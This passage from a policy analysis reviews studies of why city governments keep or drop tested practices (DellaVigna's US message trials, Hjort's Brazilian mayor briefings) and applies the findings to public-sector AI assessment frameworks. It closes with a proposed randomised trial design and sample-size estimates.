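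Well-run cities might also have sent more messages to begin with and been better at keeping improvements. To test this, DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the ten cities that had tested both kinds of message, and the gap was still about 59 percentage points. Departments within a city can differ too, and the check on this was weaker. The researchers counted the forms that departments posted online and found that departments with existing messages were somewhat more likely to post them, so differences in capacity could explain part of the gap.

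The best evidence for inertia is that cities that failed to keep a new message always sent nothing at all, instead of switching to wording they preferred. An existing letter goes out every year unless someone stops it, but a new one goes out again only if someone arranges it.

Evidence seems to have mattered more when a city was going to send a message anyway. Among the 21 trials of existing messages, cities kept nine of the ten changes with a significant benefit and five of the other eleven. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it is only suggestive.

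"Inertia" is still a broad explanation. Emails cost almost nothing to send, but someone has to compile the list of recipients, so the comparison is stronger evidence against postage as the obstacle than against staff time. The researchers asked officials what would help them keep a successful change. They received responses about 25 trials in which a city had dropped a change that worked, and responses from 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups rated priority from decision makers highest, above extra staff, training or funding, and rated reminders and stronger evidence lowest. One official explained that if a manager doesn't expect evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list".

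The 55-point gap is observational. The cities randomised who received which message, but nobody randomised whether a trial used an old message or a new one, or whether the city kept it. Existing messages were more often about collecting money (43%, against 17% of new ones), which a city has an obvious reason to continue. The gap was 60 points after the researchers adjusted for policy area and many other differences, so it is unlikely to be entirely spurious. But 73 trials are too few to adjust for everything, so the gap is not a reliable estimate of how much a city would gain by moving a new task into an old procedure.

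### What Brazilian mayors did with research findings

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomised an attempt to change policy in Brazil (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). They worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 conference for newly elected and re-elected mayors, and invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor showed an example letter and presented trials in which such letters had got more people to pay. Attendees also received a short written brief.

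About 38% of the invited mayors attended, and almost no uninvited mayors did. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned mayors and finance staff without knowing which group each municipality was in. They reached someone in 81% of the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 32% of respondents said their municipality used reminders.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, rather than attendees with non-attendees, because mayors who choose to attend a session on tax may be keener than the rest. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who didn't come. They estimate that attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The invitation alone therefore raised use by about four points (0.38 × 10.3).

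Finance staff reported almost the same effect as mayors did, which makes it less likely that mayors were giving the answer the researchers wanted. But mayors heard of the idea, saw a template and learned the evidence in the same session, so a plain recommendation from the same trusted association might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they chose a cheap and easy policy.

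The Brazilian and American results are compatible. Some Brazilian mayors may have lacked the information, whereas the American cities already had their own results and mostly lacked a routine for acting on them. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was much more persuasive in municipalities that already sent a letter. This estimate only weakly supports their theory, because a different model fits the data about as well and nobody had recorded which municipalities sent letters before the conference.

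### Do the results apply to AI frameworks?

The 67% figure is probably much too optimistic for an AI framework, even one that fits into an existing procedure. A city that rewords its tax letter does hardly any extra work and can count the money that comes in. An AI assessment takes many hours of staff time, and its main benefit is preventing harm, which is hard to count. An honest assessment may also stop a project that a manager wants.

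Inertia also affects letters and assessments differently. Once someone changes the template for a letter, every later letter has the new wording without anyone having to think about it. If a ministry adds AI questions to a form that agencies already use, inertia will keep the questions on the form, but agencies can fill it in for years without answering them carefully.

A framework that needs its own new procedure will probably lapse once the outside help ends, even if it worked well. A commissioner should put the most important questions into something the agency will do anyway, such as approving a purchase or completing a data protection assessment. DellaVigna and colleagues cite similar evidence from American development aid, where projects that used existing distribution channels were about three times as likely to spread widely, though they may also have been cheaper.

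The finding that evidence has little influence on adoption is harder to apply to AI assessments. Agencies have almost no trial results on them, so nobody knows how agencies would respond to good results. The American study suggests that evidence of effectiveness would not be enough to sustain a separate procedure, but that it might help an agency choose between two sets of questions for a form it already uses.

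The Brazilian experiment suggests that briefings might get more agencies to try a framework, since many officials have never heard of the ones written for them. But most mayors already wanted more tax revenue and learned of a cheap way to raise it, while a director who hears about an AI assessment may learn mainly that it could delay a launch.

### A feasible trial

A ministry that wants every agency to use an assessment can rarely train them all at once, so some have to wait. If it drew lots to decide the order, it could measure the assessment's effect at little extra cost. It could test trained moderators, whom many Dutch participants wanted, at the same time:

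1. Before the draw, each agency lists the AI systems it expects to launch in the next year and files their designs and draft contracts.
2. The ministry divides the agencies at random into three groups. One gets the assessment and a moderator, one gets the assessment alone, and one waits a year.
3. After a year, outside reviewers who don't know the groups compare each system with its original design. They record whether the agency added a safeguard, narrowed the system's use, delayed it or dropped it.
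4. A year later, the reviewers look at new systems in the first two groups to see whether the practice has lasted without the moderator.

Listing the systems before agencies learn their groups stops them from leaving out awkward ones. The list would also show whether waiting agencies rushed launches to avoid the assessment. Completed forms would not count as success, but the ministry could record them to see how often agencies completed a form without changing the system.

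The ministry should assign whole agencies rather than teams, because colleagues share documents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomisation and the controls against such contamination before a trial starts. Agencies that buy from the same supplier might need to be in the same group, since a supplier that fixes a fault for one customer may fix it for all.

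Before the random draw, agencies should also agree to accept whichever group they are assigned. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), an experiment at Ireland's central bank, mostly let staff choose between two tasks to reduce dropout. The data task attracted more technical staff, which may be why even its control group scored well.

The main difficulty is the number of agencies required. Suppose, with invented figures, that agencies would substantially change 20% of systems without the assessment, 40% with it and 60% with a moderator as well. Suppose also that each agency launches three systems, and that systems from the same agency tend to resemble one another (a correlation of 0.2). The trial would then need about 44 agencies per group, or 132 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The guidelines recommend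 a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's impact, which would raise the total to about 225.

If the 21 agencies that volunteered for the Digital Transformation Agency's pilot in Australia had been split into two groups, the pilot could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20% to almost 60%. The roughly 340 Dutch municipalities would be enough if the ministry assigned the order itself instead of relying on volunteers. But many small municipalities may launch no AI in a given year, so the trial might have to include simpler algorithms or run longer.

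A team could change a system without improving it, for example by adding a warning that nobody reads, and the reviewers would have to decide whether that counts. For some systems, the reviewers could test the output directly, as Cowgill and Dell'Acqua did. With a fraud model, for example, they could change only the claimant's neighbourhood and see whether the risk score changed.

A ministry with too few moderators could drop that comparison and instead test where to put the questions. It would randomly assign half the agencies to complete a separate assessment and the other half to answer the same questions within their existing data protection assessment. The American researchers could only observe the difference between new and existing procedures, without assigning agencies to either.
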